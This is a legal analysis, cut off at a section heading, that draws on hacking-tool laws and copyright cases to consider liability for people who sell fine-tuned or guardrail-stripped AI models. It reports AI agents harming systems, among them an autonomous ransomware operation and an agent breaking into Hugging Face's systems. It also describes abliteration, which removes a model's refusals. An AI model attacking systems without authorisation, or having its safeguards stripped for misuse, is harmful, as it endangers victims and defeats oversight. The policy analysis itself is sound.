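# Lessons from hacking tool laws for regulating sellers of AI models

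## What is sold, and what the law asks about the seller

Hacking tool laws make it a crime to supply software for breaking into computers. A person can commit the offence by making the program, selling it or, in some countries, merely offering it, without accessing anyone else's computer. Most of these offences are newer than the laws against breaking in. They took effect in Germany in 2007 and in England in 2008, a few years after a European treaty on cybercrime called for them.

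Hacking tools are often also used to defend computers, so an outright ban would take them away from defenders too. Legislators and courts have therefore also considered what the seller intended, how they advertised, and what they knew about their customers. Since 2023, a market has grown for AI models that help with tasks the large developers' models refuse, and the same questions apply to sellers in this market.

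### The products

An intrusion tool is software that someone makes or uses to enter, spy on or disrupt a computer without permission. One common kind is the remote access tool, a program for controlling another computer at a distance, with or without its owner's consent. Security testers, whom companies pay to attack their systems, buy intrusion tools, and so do criminals. Most of those criminals have fairly low skills and rely on an online criminal marketplace for tools and expertise, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Cybercrime*, a guide for prosecutors in England and Wales.

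An exploit is code or a technique that takes advantage of a flaw in software. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed. Exploit brokers buy exploits from the people who find them and resell them, usually to governments. Criminals have their own supply of exploits. CISA, FBI and HHS's *#StopRansomware* (2025), an advisory that the three US agencies updated in August 2026, describes how the Medusa group, which locks victims' files and demands a ransom, has used exploits up to a week before the flaw was made public. The agencies see no sign that the group finds the flaws itself; it gets early access from sources they have not identified.

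Spyware gathers information from a device and sends it to someone else. Governments buy expensive spyware to get into the phones of suspects and sometimes critics. Private customers buy stalkerware, which is spyware for secretly watching partners, relatives or others.

The newer products are AI models and changes to them. A fine-tuned model is an existing model that someone has trained further to change what it does well or which requests it refuses. The existing model is often open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and change its trained parameters. Buyers include security firms, businesses that want a model for their own trade, and people who want help with fraud or writing malware.

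Guardrails are the training and filters that make a model refuse or block certain requests. Some people remove them for a fee. Their customers want the model to stop refusing their requests, and can include security researchers, novelists and swindlers. Here, "model seller" means anyone other than the original developer who supplies a fine-tuned model or removes guardrails for others.

Such models have quickly become more useful to criminals. The first documented ransomware operation that a language model carried out entirely by itself took place in July 2026, according to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026).

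### One scanner, two users

A network scanner tries to connect to the numbered ports on each machine in a network and uses the responses to list the machines and the services they run. A hospital's system administrator might run a scan, find an old database server that a colleague left open to the internet, and close it off. An attacker could run the same command, get the same output, and break in through that server. Software with both lawful and criminal uses is called a dual-use tool.

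The best-known scanner is Nmap. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists it among services for defenders, but recommends discretion on its *Network Mapper* page because the tool "may be used for malicious purpose". CISA, the FBI and HHS report that the Medusa group maps its victims' networks with two legitimate scanners, Advanced IP Scanner and SoftPerfect Network Scanner. By April 2026 the group had hit more than 500 victims.

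Criminals also use publicly available tools other than scanners. *#StopRansomware* (2026), an advisory by the FBI, CISA and partner agencies on another ransomware group, Gunra, lists fourteen that the group uses. They include the file archiver 7-Zip, the office chat program Slack, a Microsoft code editor and Mimikatz, which extracts login credentials from Windows machines. The agencies warn readers not to treat the use of any of these tools as malicious without evidence that a criminal is behind it. A court would view the seller of an archiver differently from the seller of a credential extractor. But security testers buy and use even Mimikatz, so a list of forbidden programs would settle few cases.

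Even when the facts of a scan are known, people may disagree about how to interpret them. Nmap's *Legal Issues* describes the case of Scott Moulton, a consultant who maintained a Georgia county's emergency call system. In December 1999 he scanned connected networks to check that a new link would not endanger the system, and he also scanned a competitor's server. The competitor went to the police, who arrested him. A court held in the related civil case that the scan broke neither federal nor state computer crime law. Prosecutors eventually dropped the charges, but by then Moulton had run up a six-figure legal bill.

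### Two routes to the supplier

A prosecutor can charge the supplier with aiding and abetting somebody else's crime, or with conspiracy. Aiding and abetting means helping another person commit a crime while having the mental state the law requires. The helper is then guilty too, and in English and American law faces the same maximum sentence as the person who committed the crime. Conspiracy is an agreement to commit a crime, and the agreement is itself the offence. Both charges require a link between the supplier and particular people, and a reasonably specific crime. Aiding and abetting also requires that somebody went on to commit or attempt that crime.

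That tie may be easy to show when one toolmaker supplies one gang, but it is much harder when the seller has hundreds of customers and has met none of them. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act*, a companion guide for prosecutors, summarises the case of a teenager named Mudd, who devised a program for flooding computers with traffic, sometimes used it himself and sometimes supplied it for payment. The attacks totalled 1.7 million. Prosecutors could not practically match each attack to a customer, and then show that each customer had some understanding with the seller.

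Prosecutors face the same problem with online marketplaces. The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance warns that there may be too little evidence of one large conspiracy among a marketplace's users, since their dealings look like separate transactions. It suggests charging sellers instead with doing something capable of encouraging or assisting one or more offences, in the belief that at least one of them will be committed. This English offence requires a much looser link between the seller and a specific crime. The prosecutor need not show which offence the seller had in mind, and the seller can be guilty even if no customer commits one.

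Legislators can also make supply a crime in its own right, as hacking tool laws do. The offence is complete when the seller hands over the tool or, under some statutes, offers it. Britain's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, for instance, covers anyone who "supplies or offers to supply" an article in the belief that it is likely to be used in a computer offence, even if there is no victim and no break-in. The maximum sentence is low, two years compared with ten for impairing a computer. The larger drawback is that the offence depends heavily on the seller's state of mind. Handing over software is an everyday act, and when the law doesn't require anyone to have used the tool in a crime, little else separates the offence from ordinary trade.

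### Six states of mind and a crowbar

Criminal lawyers grade states of mind by how blameworthy they are. In *Borden v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court had to decide whether a reckless assault counts as a "violent felony" under a sentencing law. Justice Elena Kagan's opinion, as reproduced by FindLaw, lists four states of mind in descending order of blame: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. The definitions of the first three come from the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes. The American Law Institute (2021), which drafted the Code, quotes them in its note on the case.

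Two other states of mind matter for sellers. One is the belief that criminal use is likely, which the British supply offence requires. The other is conditional intent (*Eventualvorsatz* in German), which means foreseeing that a crime may follow and accepting that possibility. The table applies all six states to a shopkeeper who sells a crowbar to a man who turns out to be a burglar.

| State of mind | What the prosecution must show | The shopkeeper |
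|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The seller "consciously desires" the crime | Sells the bar so that the man will rob the jeweller next door, for a share of the takings |
| Knowledge | The seller is aware that the crime is "practically certain to follow" | Hears the man say he will rob the jeweller tonight, would rather he didn't, and takes the money |
| Belief that use is likely | The seller thinks the crime probable | Hears him ask which bar opens a steel shutter most quietly, and concludes that he is probably a burglar |
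| Conditional intent | The seller sees the crime as a real possibility and accepts it | Thinks the man might be a burglar and decides that he can live with that |
| Recklessness | The seller "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" | Has the same thought, trusts that it will come to nothing, and does not ask the obvious question |
| Negligence | The seller should have seen the risk but did not | Serves him without noticing remarks that would have alarmed any attentive shopkeeper |

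Purpose and knowledge differ in whether the person wants the result. Kagan gives the examples of a driver who steers at a neighbour he hates and a getaway driver who would prefer a clear road but knowingly runs down the pedestrian in his way. Under her reading of the statute, both use force against a person. A software seller who is sure of what a customer will do, but regrets it, is in the getaway driver's position.

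A test of the seller's belief is harder to apply to a program sold in many copies than to a single crowbar. The Crown Prosecution Service tells its prosecutors that mere suspicion is not enough for the British offence. Suppose a program has a thousand buyers, each with an independent one per cent chance of being a criminal. No single copy is likely to be used in a crime, but the chance that all thousand buyers are honest is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about one in 23,000, so the seller can be practically certain that some copy will be. Whether the seller "believes" that the article is likely to be used for crime depends on whether the article is the copy or the program, and the wording of the offence does not obviously settle that.

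Conditional intent differs from recklessness in the seller's attitude to the risk. Both shopkeepers see the same risk, but one accepts that the crime may happen, while the other trusts that it will not. The six states therefore do not form a perfectly even scale, since a seller can accept a crime that he thinks fairly improbable. German law counts conditional intent as a form of intent, so a German offence that simply requires intent can cover sellers whom an American statute requiring purpose would not.

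Laroche, in *No sentencing enhancements for recklessness convictions under federal Armed Career Criminal Act*, reports that Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting in *Borden*, called the difference between recklessness and knowledge "thin". That difference decided whether Charles Borden faced a maximum of ten years in prison or a minimum of fifteen. Many sellers of dual-use tools fall in the middle of the table, because very few want the crime and few can honestly claim they never thought of the risk. The word a supply offence uses for the seller's mental state can therefore matter as much to them as it did to Borden.

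### Evidence of intent, and who must prove it

Nmap's guide objects to laws of this kind because intent is "subjective and hard to divine". That is a fair worry for a toolmaker who might have to explain his intent to a foreign jury. But courts routinely infer intent from conduct, and the same guide gives an example in which a port scan alone may mean little, but a scan followed closely by an exploit leaves little doubt.

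Three tests apply to a seller's conduct. The purpose test is whether the maker designed or adapted the product to commit crimes. The marketing test is whether the seller advertised or distributed it for criminal use. The customer knowledge test is what the seller knew or believed about what buyers would do. A crowbar passes the purpose test, but a shopkeeper who puts up a sign saying "opens any jeweller's shutter" may fail the marketing test, and one who has sold the same man a crowbar before each of three burglaries may fail the customer knowledge test.

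When the evidence is inconclusive, the result depends on who has to prove what. Normally the prosecution must prove every part of an offence beyond reasonable doubt, and for the British supply offence that includes the seller's intent or belief. A reverse burden makes the defendant prove a defence instead of making the prosecution disprove it. In English law, for example, a person who carries a blade in public is guilty unless he proves that he had a good reason or lawful authority. The defendant usually has to show only that his account is more likely true than false. Under a milder rule, he need only point to some evidence for his defence, and the prosecution must then disprove it.

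A law could punish the sale of any crowbar later used in a burglary unless the shopkeeper proved that he had asked what it was for. A shopkeeper who asked but kept no record might well lose. The argument for putting the burden of proof on the seller is that he has records the prosecutor lacks. The objection is that a jury must convict him if it can't decide whether he asked. This objection is stronger for dual-use goods than for most others, because honest and dishonest sellers' sales look so similar.

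### Where a model differs from a tool

Happe and colleagues contrast conventional hacking tools with AI agents, which are models connected to software that lets them act on other computers. They describe a conventional tool as having a countable set of actions, settings that limit the damage, and a need for some skill to run it. An agent receives a goal and chooses its own steps, it may choose differently on the next run, and a novice can operate it. They say building an agent is more like teaching students a method than writing an attack on one target. They consider this combination of features new, though they concede that each has some precedent in older tools. For example, Metasploit, a kit of ready-made exploits, had already put attacks within reach of more people.

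The purpose test depends on whether a product was built to commit a crime, which makes it hard to apply to a general model. The same model can write a love letter, a tax return or ransomware, and it wasn't built for any one of these in particular. But someone who fine-tunes a model on thousands of fraudulent emails has given it something close to a purpose.

Generality also makes it harder to say what a seller foresaw. Happe and colleagues imagine a toolmaker who builds an agent with the best safeguards available at the time, and a user who later swaps in a newer model that can get around them. The toolmaker's code has not changed, but the product now does things he could not reasonably have anticipated, so Happe and colleagues see little basis for blaming him.

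The other difference is that open-weight models often come with guardrails, which users can bypass or delete. Nmap does not refuse to scan a bank, so nobody can sell a version with the refusals removed. One method of removing them from a model, abliteration, finds the pattern inside the model that is associated with refusing and suppresses it. Customers who buy this service are paying to have the refusals removed. The seller adds no new skill at breaking into computers, because the model already had that skill.

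People can have legitimate reasons to pay for that. After an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, Hugging Face wanted to use Anthropic's model Opus to investigate. Opus refused because of its cybersecurity safeguards, so Hugging Face did the forensic work with an open-weight model.

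## 1984–2026: Copying tools, and judging a product by its design and marketing

Copyright owners were suing the makers of copying machines years before most countries had hacking tool laws. They wanted to hold sellers who had copied nothing themselves responsible for their customers' copying, much as prosecutors now pursue sellers of intrusion tools over their customers' hacking. These disputes produced early versions of the purpose and marketing tests, and a long argument over whether a seller's knowledge of its customers should count toward liability.

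### The video recorder

Owners of Sony's Betamax, a home video recorder, could record a programme to watch later or make copies to sell. Universal City Studios and other copyright owners sued Sony and its retailers for contributing to illegal copying, but lost by five votes to four in the U.S. Supreme Court in 1984 (*Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.*). The lower court had found that the machine had no substantial lawful use. The majority disagreed because it considered recording for later viewing lawful, and it held that the sellers were not liable because the Betamax was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses".

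Under this rule, a product only has to be "capable" of substantial lawful use. Judges do not count how many buyers copy illegally, and lawful use need not be more common than unlawful use. It also did not matter that Sony could guess some buyers would copy illegally. A supplier is liable only if the product has practically no lawful use, so the rule is very lenient toward dual-use tools. The network scanner Nmap would pass easily, and the credential extractor Mimikatz probably would too, since security testers also use it.

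### Section 1201

In 1998 Congress adopted a much stricter rule for one class of product. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) protects digital locks, meaning measures such as encryption that control who can open or copy a work. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems* gives the text. Section 1201 forbids anyone to make, import, offer or provide a product or service for getting round such a lock if any one of these is true:

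- someone designed or produced it primarily for that purpose;
- it has only limited commercially significant purpose or use apart from getting round the lock;
- the seller markets it for getting round the lock, or a partner does so with the seller's knowledge.

The conditions on design and marketing are the purpose test and the marketing test in statutory form. The condition on other uses resembates the *Sony* rule but is much harsher. One substantial lawful use was enough to save the Betamax. Under section 1201, that use must be something other than breaking the lock, and the product can still fail on its design or marketing. If a reader uses a program to unlock an electronic book she has bought and keep a backup, her copying may be lawful, but that does not help the program's seller, because she is still using the program to break a lock.

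None of the three conditions depends on what the seller knew about buyers. The ban also covers services, and Microsoft has since invoked it against people who sold a way around the guardrails of its AI service.

Congress made narrow exceptions for defenders. A person may distribute a tool for the "sole purpose" of security testing that the computer's owner has authorised, and an encryption researcher may share tools with collaborators. A firm that sells to the general public would struggle to show that testing was its only purpose.

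A copyright owner can sue a seller who breaches section 1201. The court may set damages at between $200 and $2,500 per device even if the seller did not know that the sale was illegal, but may reduce them if he proves that he had no reason to think it was. Under section 1204, the breach is a crime only if the seller acted "willfully" and for commercial advantage or private financial gain, so someone who gives away a lock-breaking program may lose a lawsuit without being a criminal. A first offence carries up to five years in prison and a $500,000 fine, and later offences up to twice that. Section 1204 does not define "willfully", and the verdict in the first criminal trial under the Act depended on that word.

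### ElcomSoft

ElcomSoft, a Moscow software company, sold a program that removed restrictions from electronic books in an Adobe format. Publishers used the restrictions for purposes such as tying a book to one computer or stopping the buyer from printing it. The program let buyers move a book to a second computer, but they could just as easily send copies to strangers. In July 2001, US authorities arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, one of the company's programmers, after he gave a talk about the program at a hacker conference in Las Vegas. Programmers protested, and Adobe withdrew its support for the case against him. Prosecutors then set aside his charges in return for his testimony against ElcomSoft.

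ElcomSoft first asked the judge, Ronald Whyte, to dismiss the indictment as too vague. Congress had deliberately left people free to break copying restrictions for fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying for purposes such as criticism, teaching and research. ElcomSoft argued that Congress must therefore have banned only tools meant for infringement, and that no toolmaker could tell which those were. Whyte disagreed in *United States v. Elcom Ltd* (2002), decided in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. He held that Congress had banned the sale of all tools for breaking the restrictions because people would mostly use them to infringe. This meant that nobody could lawfully sell a reader a program to strip the restrictions from her own book, even if she could lawfully strip them herself for a fair use.

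ElcomSoft had also pointed to laws on burglary tools and drug paraphernalia, which tie an object to an unlawful purpose. Whyte thought the comparison did not help the company, because a legislature needs that link to distinguish lawful crowbars from unlawful ones, and Congress had not tried to draw such a distinction among circumvention tools.

*ElcomSoft verdict* (Bowman, 2002) reported that both sides agreed at the trial in December 2002 that ElcomSoft had sold software designed to crack copyright protections, so the case depended on the company's state of mind. The prosecution said the company had made a tool for burglars and knew all along that it was breaking the law. Sklyarov and ElcomSoft's president testified that they had not thought the program illegal and had not meant people to use it on books they hadn't paid for. An Adobe engineer conceded that two firms hired to search the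 web for unauthorised copies had found none. Judge Whyte told the jurors that they could convict only if the company's representatives knew their actions were illegal and intended to violate the law.

The jury acquitted ElcomSoft. The jurors believed that the product broke the DMCA but that the company had not done so knowingly, according to Pinsent Masons' *Jury acquits Russian developers in landmark copyright case*. The foreman, Dennis Strader, said the jurors had found the Act confusing themselves and could believe that Russian executives had not fully understood it. ElcomSoft had sold only 25 copies and had withdrawn the program within five days of hearing that it might be illegal. Fair use also influenced the jurors, even though it was no defence. In a news report that Reinhold copied to a mailing list, Strader said that under the ebook formats "you have no rights at all", and that the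 jury had trouble with that idea.

Wilfulness in this sense concerns what the seller knew about the law, not what he knew about his customers. The requirement is generous to sellers, since ignorance of the law is ordinarily no excuse. But a seller who carries on after a clear warning can hardly use the defence that ElcomSoft gave the jury.

### Two console cases

Game consoles check that a disc is genuine before playing it. Prosecutors said Matthew Crippen, a hotel car-parking manager in California, ran a small business modifying Xbox 360 disc drives so the consoles would accept copied games. Gizmodo describes the case as the first American jury trial to test the DMCA's lock-breaking rules on consoles. Crippen faced two charges, each with a maximum sentence of five years in prison.

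The trial heard only one witness, Tony Rosario, an undercover agent for the games industry's trade association who had secretly filmed Crippen accepting $60 to modify a console. The prosecutors had proposed telling the jury that the government need not prove Crippen acted wilfully. The judge, Philip Gutierrez, berated them for this, as Techdirt's *New Judicial Hero* (2010) recounts, and retreated from an earlier ruling that Crippen could not argue fair use. On the morning of Rosario's testimony, Gutierrez told the prosecutors that they must show Crippen had known his work was illegal, according to a news report in Slashdot's *Xbox Modding Trial Dismissed* (2010).

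Rosario then testified that Crippen had put a pirated game into the console to check that the modification worked. The prosecution now needed evidence of this kind, but it was in none of Rosario's reports. According to The Register's *Xbox modder prosecution dropped like white-hot potato* (2010), the prosecutors had heard of it the Sunday before and had not told the defence. They dropped the charges "based on fairness".

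So the case collapsed over procedure, and the jury never considered some awkward technical questions. bunnie studios' *USA v. Crippen*, written by the engineer who was to testify as an expert, explains one of them. The console has the drive measure physical features of the disc that an ordinary burner cannot reproduce. Crippen's modification made the drive look up the expected answers in a table instead, but the table was on the copied disc, so the modification did nothing until a customer supplied such a disc. Makers of incomplete tools can still fairly ask whether a seller commits the offence when the buyer must add an essential part.

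Gary Bowser's case had no such gaps. Bowser ran the websites of Team Xecuter, a group that sold devices for playing pirated games on the Nintendo Switch and other consoles. He announced products and answered customers' questions. According to the indictment, as described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Members of Notorious Videogame Piracy Group “Team Xecuter” in Custody*, the group sometimes claimed to be helping enthusiasts who wanted to write their own games. Yet several of its devices came with pirated games already loaded. It also helped build online libraries of pirated games and charged customers for a licence that let them play the games.

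Bowser pleaded guilty to two of eleven charges in October 2021 and agreed that the group's motive had always been piracy for profit, GeekWire reports. The government asked for a five-year sentence. His lawyers asked for 19 months, saying that others had run the operation and made the large profits, according to TorrentFreak (2022). The judge sentenced him to 40 months. He also agreed to pay Nintendo $4.5 million, according to *Public voice and principal salesperson for notorious videogame piracy group sentenced* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Washington).

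Crippen and Team Xecuter both offered a way past a console's checks. The evidence against Bowser was far stronger because Team Xecuter had sold piracy as part of the package, and his job was to talk to customers about it. The cover story about hobbyists was weak because the device came full of stolen games. But Bowser pleaded guilty, so no jury weighed this evidence, and three prosecutions are a thin basis for generalising about section 1201. Asay (2024), who studied the section's use empirically, notes that most of what people believed about it came from a few prominent court opinions.

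### Advertising for infringers

Section 1201 applies only to tools for breaking digital locks, so it did not cover file-sharing programs. When the film studio MGM and other copyright owners sued Grokster and StreamCast, two distributors of such programs, the distributors relied on the *Sony* rule because their software had lawful uses. The lower courts ruled for them.

The Supreme Court reversed in *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios, Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd.* (2005). Justice David Souter held that a person who distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the infringement that follows. Lawyers call this the inducement rule. The plaintiff must show this object through the distributor's clear expression or other affirmative steps. The device's lawful uses then make no difference, according to FindLaw's summary of the case.

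Three kinds of evidence could satisfy the test. The distributors had advertised to people who used earlier infringing services. They had not built filters or other ways to screen out infringing files. Their revenue also depended on heavy use of the software, and most of that use was infringing. The Court added that failing to prevent infringement would not be enough by itself, so the missing filters counted only alongside the other evidence. Ordinary business acts such as technical support and product updates would not be enough either, according to the headnotes to the U.S. Supreme Court opinion.

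Under this rule, one firm can be liable for distributing a program when another firm distributing the same program is not. This is an advantage for dual-use tools, because a court can punish a seller who seeks criminal customers without banning the product for everyone else. The disadvantage is that a careful seller can say nothing incriminating and let customers find him. A German court later gave advertising a similar role in judging hacking tools.

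### Knowing that customers infringe

Cox Communications, an American internet provider with about six million subscribers, received thousands of reports about particular customers, unlike the suppliers in *Sony* and *Grokster*. Over roughly two years, a firm working for music companies sent Cox 163,148 notices identifying connections used to share music illegally. Cox warned and suspended subscribers, but it cut off only 32 for infringement while disconnecting hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Sony Music, a sister company of the firm that had won in 1984, sued Cox along with other copyright owners, and a jury awarded them $1 billion.

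An appeals court threw out the award but kept the finding that Cox was liable, reasoning that it is culpable to supply a product knowing that the recipient will use it to infringe. The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning on 25 March 2026 in *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al*. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven justices that a provider is liable only if it intended people to use its service for infringement. A plaintiff can prove this intent by showing either that the provider induced infringement, as in *Grokster*, or that it tailored the service to infringement, meaning that the service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Cox had done neither, and mere knowledge was not enough.

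Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, writes that the majority seems to have rejected an older standard that held a supplier liable if it knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it. In the terms used for sellers of hacking tools, the Court kept the purpose and marketing tests and dropped the customer knowledge test.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to this limit. She imagined a customer who tells a provider that he needs a new connection because another provider cut him off for years of piracy. Under the majority's rule, she wrote, the provider can sell him one without fear of liability. She would have applied the ordinary law of aiding and abetting, under which a court can sometimes infer intent from knowledge. For example, someone can be liable for giving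 a gun to a person he knows for certain will shoot somebody, even if he wishes no one harm.

In her view, Cox was not liable because it knew too little. A notice identified an internet connection, which might serve a family, a coffee shop or a smaller provider with thousands of customers, so Cox could not tell who was infringing. Her opinion may matter more to sellers of intrusion tools than the majority's does, because a seller who discusses each buyer's plans with him knows much more than Cox did.

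*Cox* is a civil copyright case and does not govern criminal statutes that have their own mental elements. It also does not protect every seller from copyright owners, because section 1201 bans certain tools regardless of the law on contributory infringement.

### Winny, and how many users must break the law

Japan's courts had to decide how much criminal use a developer must expect before he becomes an accomplice. In May 2002 Isamu Kaneko released Winny, a free file-sharing program that hid the sender's identity, and he kept publishing improved versions. His website told users not to exchange illegal files. In September 2003 two men used Winny to share video games and films without permission. Police arrested Kaneko in May 2004, according to TorrentFreak's *File-Sharing App Creator Not Guilty of Copyright Infringement*. Prosecutors charged him with aiding the two men's crimes.

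Three courts applied three different tests. The Kyoto District Court convicted Kaneko in 2006 and fined him 1.5 million yen, relying on how people actually used file-sharing software and on the fact that he knew of and accepted that use. The Osaka High Court acquitted him in 2009, holding that a developer is an accomplice only if he recommends the software exclusively or mainly for unlawful use. This test was close to the one in *Grokster*, but it made liability harder to establish.

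The Supreme Court of Japan's *Case charged for accessoryship to violation of the Copyright Act* (2011) upheld the acquittal and rejected the High Court's test. Nothing in the Penal Code, the judges reasoned, requires a recommendation. But they worried about discouraging software development, so they also held that a developer is not guilty merely because he sees and accepts a general possibility of infringement, even if somebody then infringes. He is an accomplice in two situations, provided that the infringement actually happens:

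- he perceives and accepts a specific and immediate risk that someone will use the program to infringe;
- it is highly probable that a wide range of users will infringe, too many to tolerate as exceptions, and he perceives and accepts that high probability.

Nobody suggested that Kaneko had known of the two men's plans. The Court accepted an estimate that about 40 per cent of the files on the network were copyrighted works exchanged without permission. Together with the program's anonymity and unrestricted release, this was enough to show that, objectively, more than an exceptional few users were infringing. The prosecution failed because the majority found too little evidence that Kaneko had recognised and accepted infringement on that scale. They found this even though he had read magazine articles recommending Winny as a safe way to infringe, had downloaded many apparently copyrighted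 files himself, and knew that the number of infringers was growing.

Shimada (2012), in *Supreme Court Decision on the 'Winny' Case*, notes that one judge, Otani, agreed with the test but would have convicted. Otani's view is understandable, since the evidence of Kaneko's awareness was not weak. The phrase "perceives and accepts" is very close to conditional intent, and judges can reasonably disagree about whether someone who knows of a growing problem has accepted it.

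The Court set no percentage. Forty per cent was enough in this case, but that was a share of files, while the test concerns people, and a few heavy users can account for much of what is shared. The figures also varied. Shimada reports that the trial court relied on a finding that more than 90 per cent of the files people exchanged with such software were subject to copyright. A developer could rarely know in advance which number a court would use. But a developer who keeps releasing new versions after seeing a reliable estimate would find it much harder to repeat Kaneko's defence.

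### Code as speech

In the United States, someone who publishes software can also argue that code is speech protected by the First Amendment. Eric Corley, who ran a hacker magazine, made this argument when film studios sued him under section 1201 for posting DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs. The studios won at trial in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (*Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes*, 2000), and an appeals court affirmed the decision the next year (*Universal v. Corley*).

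The judges agreed with Corley that code is speech but still ruled against him. According to their opinion on Leagle, Congress had aimed at the function of DeCSS, which is to unlock discs, and not at any idea it expresses. A law that restricts speech for its content must usually serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. A content-neutral law only has to serve a substantial interest without burdening much more speech than necessary, and section 1201 met this easier standard. The trial judge was more protective of web links to DeCSS, and would hold someone liable only if they knew what the link led to and had posted it in order to spread DeCSS.

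Under *Corley*, the publisher of an exploit or a set of model weights (a model's trained parameters) could therefore raise a free-speech claim, but would get little protection from it. Weights may get even less, because judges have protected machine-readable code as a translation of what a programmer wrote. Weights come out of a training process, and nobody can read ideas in them as a programmer reads source code. A publisher could reply that researchers learn from weights by studying them, and that a model produces text. Even if a court accepted this, a law aimed at what the model can do would probably have to meet only the easier standard.

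In *Rice v. Paladin*, victims' families sued Paladin Press because a contract killer had followed instructions in *Hit Man*, a murder manual it published. A federal appeals court held in 1997 that the First Amendment did not bar a claim for aiding and abetting. But Paladin had conceded, for the sake of argument, that it intended to help criminals and knew they would use the book, and few publishers will concede that again. The decision could be used against someone who posts a fraud model together with a guide for swindlers, but it is a much weaker precedent against someone who publishes a general model and merely foresees that some people will misuse it.

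In *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005), the law professor Eugene Volokh proposed a rule that depends less on motive. He distrusts tests of the speaker's purpose because a manual helps the same criminals whatever its author's purpose was, and juries have to guess what it was. His rule would protect speech that helps criminals, with three exceptions: speech to a few people whom the speaker knows to be likely criminals, published material that has almost no lawful value, and published material that could cause harm on the scale of a nuclear attack or a plague. Applied to software, the rule would protect the public release of a scanner, most exploits and an ordinary open-weight model, but not a private sale to a known gang. Weights that gave real help in making a pandemic virus might fall under the last exception, even if they also had many honest uses.

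All this assumes that software resembles a book. The usual reply is that selling a working tool is conduct rather than speech, and that a customer buys a lock-breaking program to open a lock, not to read the code. Prosecutors in the ElcomSoft case made the strongest version of this reply, that selling technology is not speech at all. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected it, answering that a ban on selling newspapers would plainly raise a First Amendment question. Judge Whyte did accept a more modest version, that Congress may regulate code "because of what the code does", even when the code also expresses something.

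That distinction works well when one person writes instructions and another must carry them out. It is less clear when an AI agent can execute a written attack plan, because the plan is then both a text and close to a working tool. Removing guardrails for a fee is an easier case. A paper that explains abliteration is speech on any of these views, but someone who applies the method to a customer's model and returns the altered weights is mostly performing a service.

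## 2001–2009: The Budapest Convention and its British and German versions

In 1998 the European Union required its members to ban the sale of pirate decoders for subscription television, a measure similar to the American ban on lock-breaking programs. The Convention on Cybercrime, known as the Budapest Convention, extended that idea to tools for attacking computers. The Council of Europe, an organisation of states separate from the European Union, opened the treaty for signature in Budapest on 23 November 2001. Canada, Japan and the United States signed alongside European governments, and the treaty took effect on 1 July 2004. It had 82 parties by 2 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026).

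Each country that joins the convention has to write its own offences and may go further than the convention requires. Britain and Germany both did, in different ways. Someone who sells an ordinary network scanner to a customer he thinks is probably a criminal can commit the British supply offence but not the German one, which covers only programs with a criminal purpose.

### Article 6 of the convention

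The provision on tools is Article 6, "Misuse of devices". The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2022) reprints it with the explanatory report, a commentary on the treaty. In a country that copied the article word for word, a prosecutor of a toolmaker or seller would have to prove that:

- the defendant made, sold, imported, distributed or otherwise made available an item, or obtained it for use;
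- the item was a device or program "designed or adapted primarily" for certain computer crimes, or a password or similar data that opens a computer system;
- he acted intentionally and "without right", which roughly means without permission or another legal justification;
- he intended someone to use the item to commit one of those crimes.

The crimes are breaking into a computer, intercepting private data, damaging data and seriously hindering a computer's operation. Computer fraud has its own article in the treaty but isn't on this list. A program that only writes convincing scam emails therefore falls outside Article 6. The treaty would apply to its seller only if he aided a fraud and intended it to happen.

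"Making available" includes putting a tool online for others to use. The drafters also meant it to cover compiling links to such tools, much as the film studios wanted section 1201 to cover links to DeCSS.

The word "primarily" in Article 6 is a compromise, according to paragraph 73 of the explanatory report. The drafters debated at length whether to cover only devices designed exclusively or specifically for crime, but decided that this would be too narrow because prosecutors could hardly ever prove such a purpose. They also rejected covering every device, including lawfully produced ones, and relying on the defendant's intent alone, which the law on counterfeiting money doesn't do either. Article 6 therefore covers devices that are "objectively" designed or adapted primarily for an offence. In the report's words, this alone "will usually exclude dual-use devices".

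The word "usually" leaves much to the courts. A virus that erases files is an easy case, and so is a scanner. A program that guesses passwords at high speed is harder, because an administrator checking staff passwords and a thief trying to open accounts need the same functions. The word "adapted" matters for sellers who did not write the original program. Someone who takes a legitimate remote access tool and removes the notice telling a computer's owner that they are being watched may have adapted it for crime, even though the original developer did nothing wrong. A fine-tuned AI model raises the same question of whether someone has adapted it for crime.

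The prosecutor must prove the seller's further intent as well as the device's criminal design. Paragraph 76 calls this further intent "specific (i.e. direct) intent", and the drafters required it to avoid criminalising people who market devices for legitimate purposes such as countering attacks. A seller who only thinks misuse is likely, or accepts that it may happen, does not have this intent. Someone who writes an unmistakable virus and sells it to an antivirus laboratory for study does not have it either.

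Article 6(2) rules out liability where the supply or possession is not for the purpose of committing an offence, "such as for the authorised testing or protection of a computer system". This adds little legally, since the explanatory report already treats such work as being "with right". It is still useful to state, and the German Constitutional Court later cited it when explaining why testers may obtain malware.

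The convention also covers possession of these items with the same criminal intent, though a country may require that a person hold several of them to be guilty. Article 6(3) lets a country opt out of everything in the article except punishing the sale or distribution of passwords and access codes. A country could therefore join the convention without making it a crime to sell a hacking program.

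### Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act

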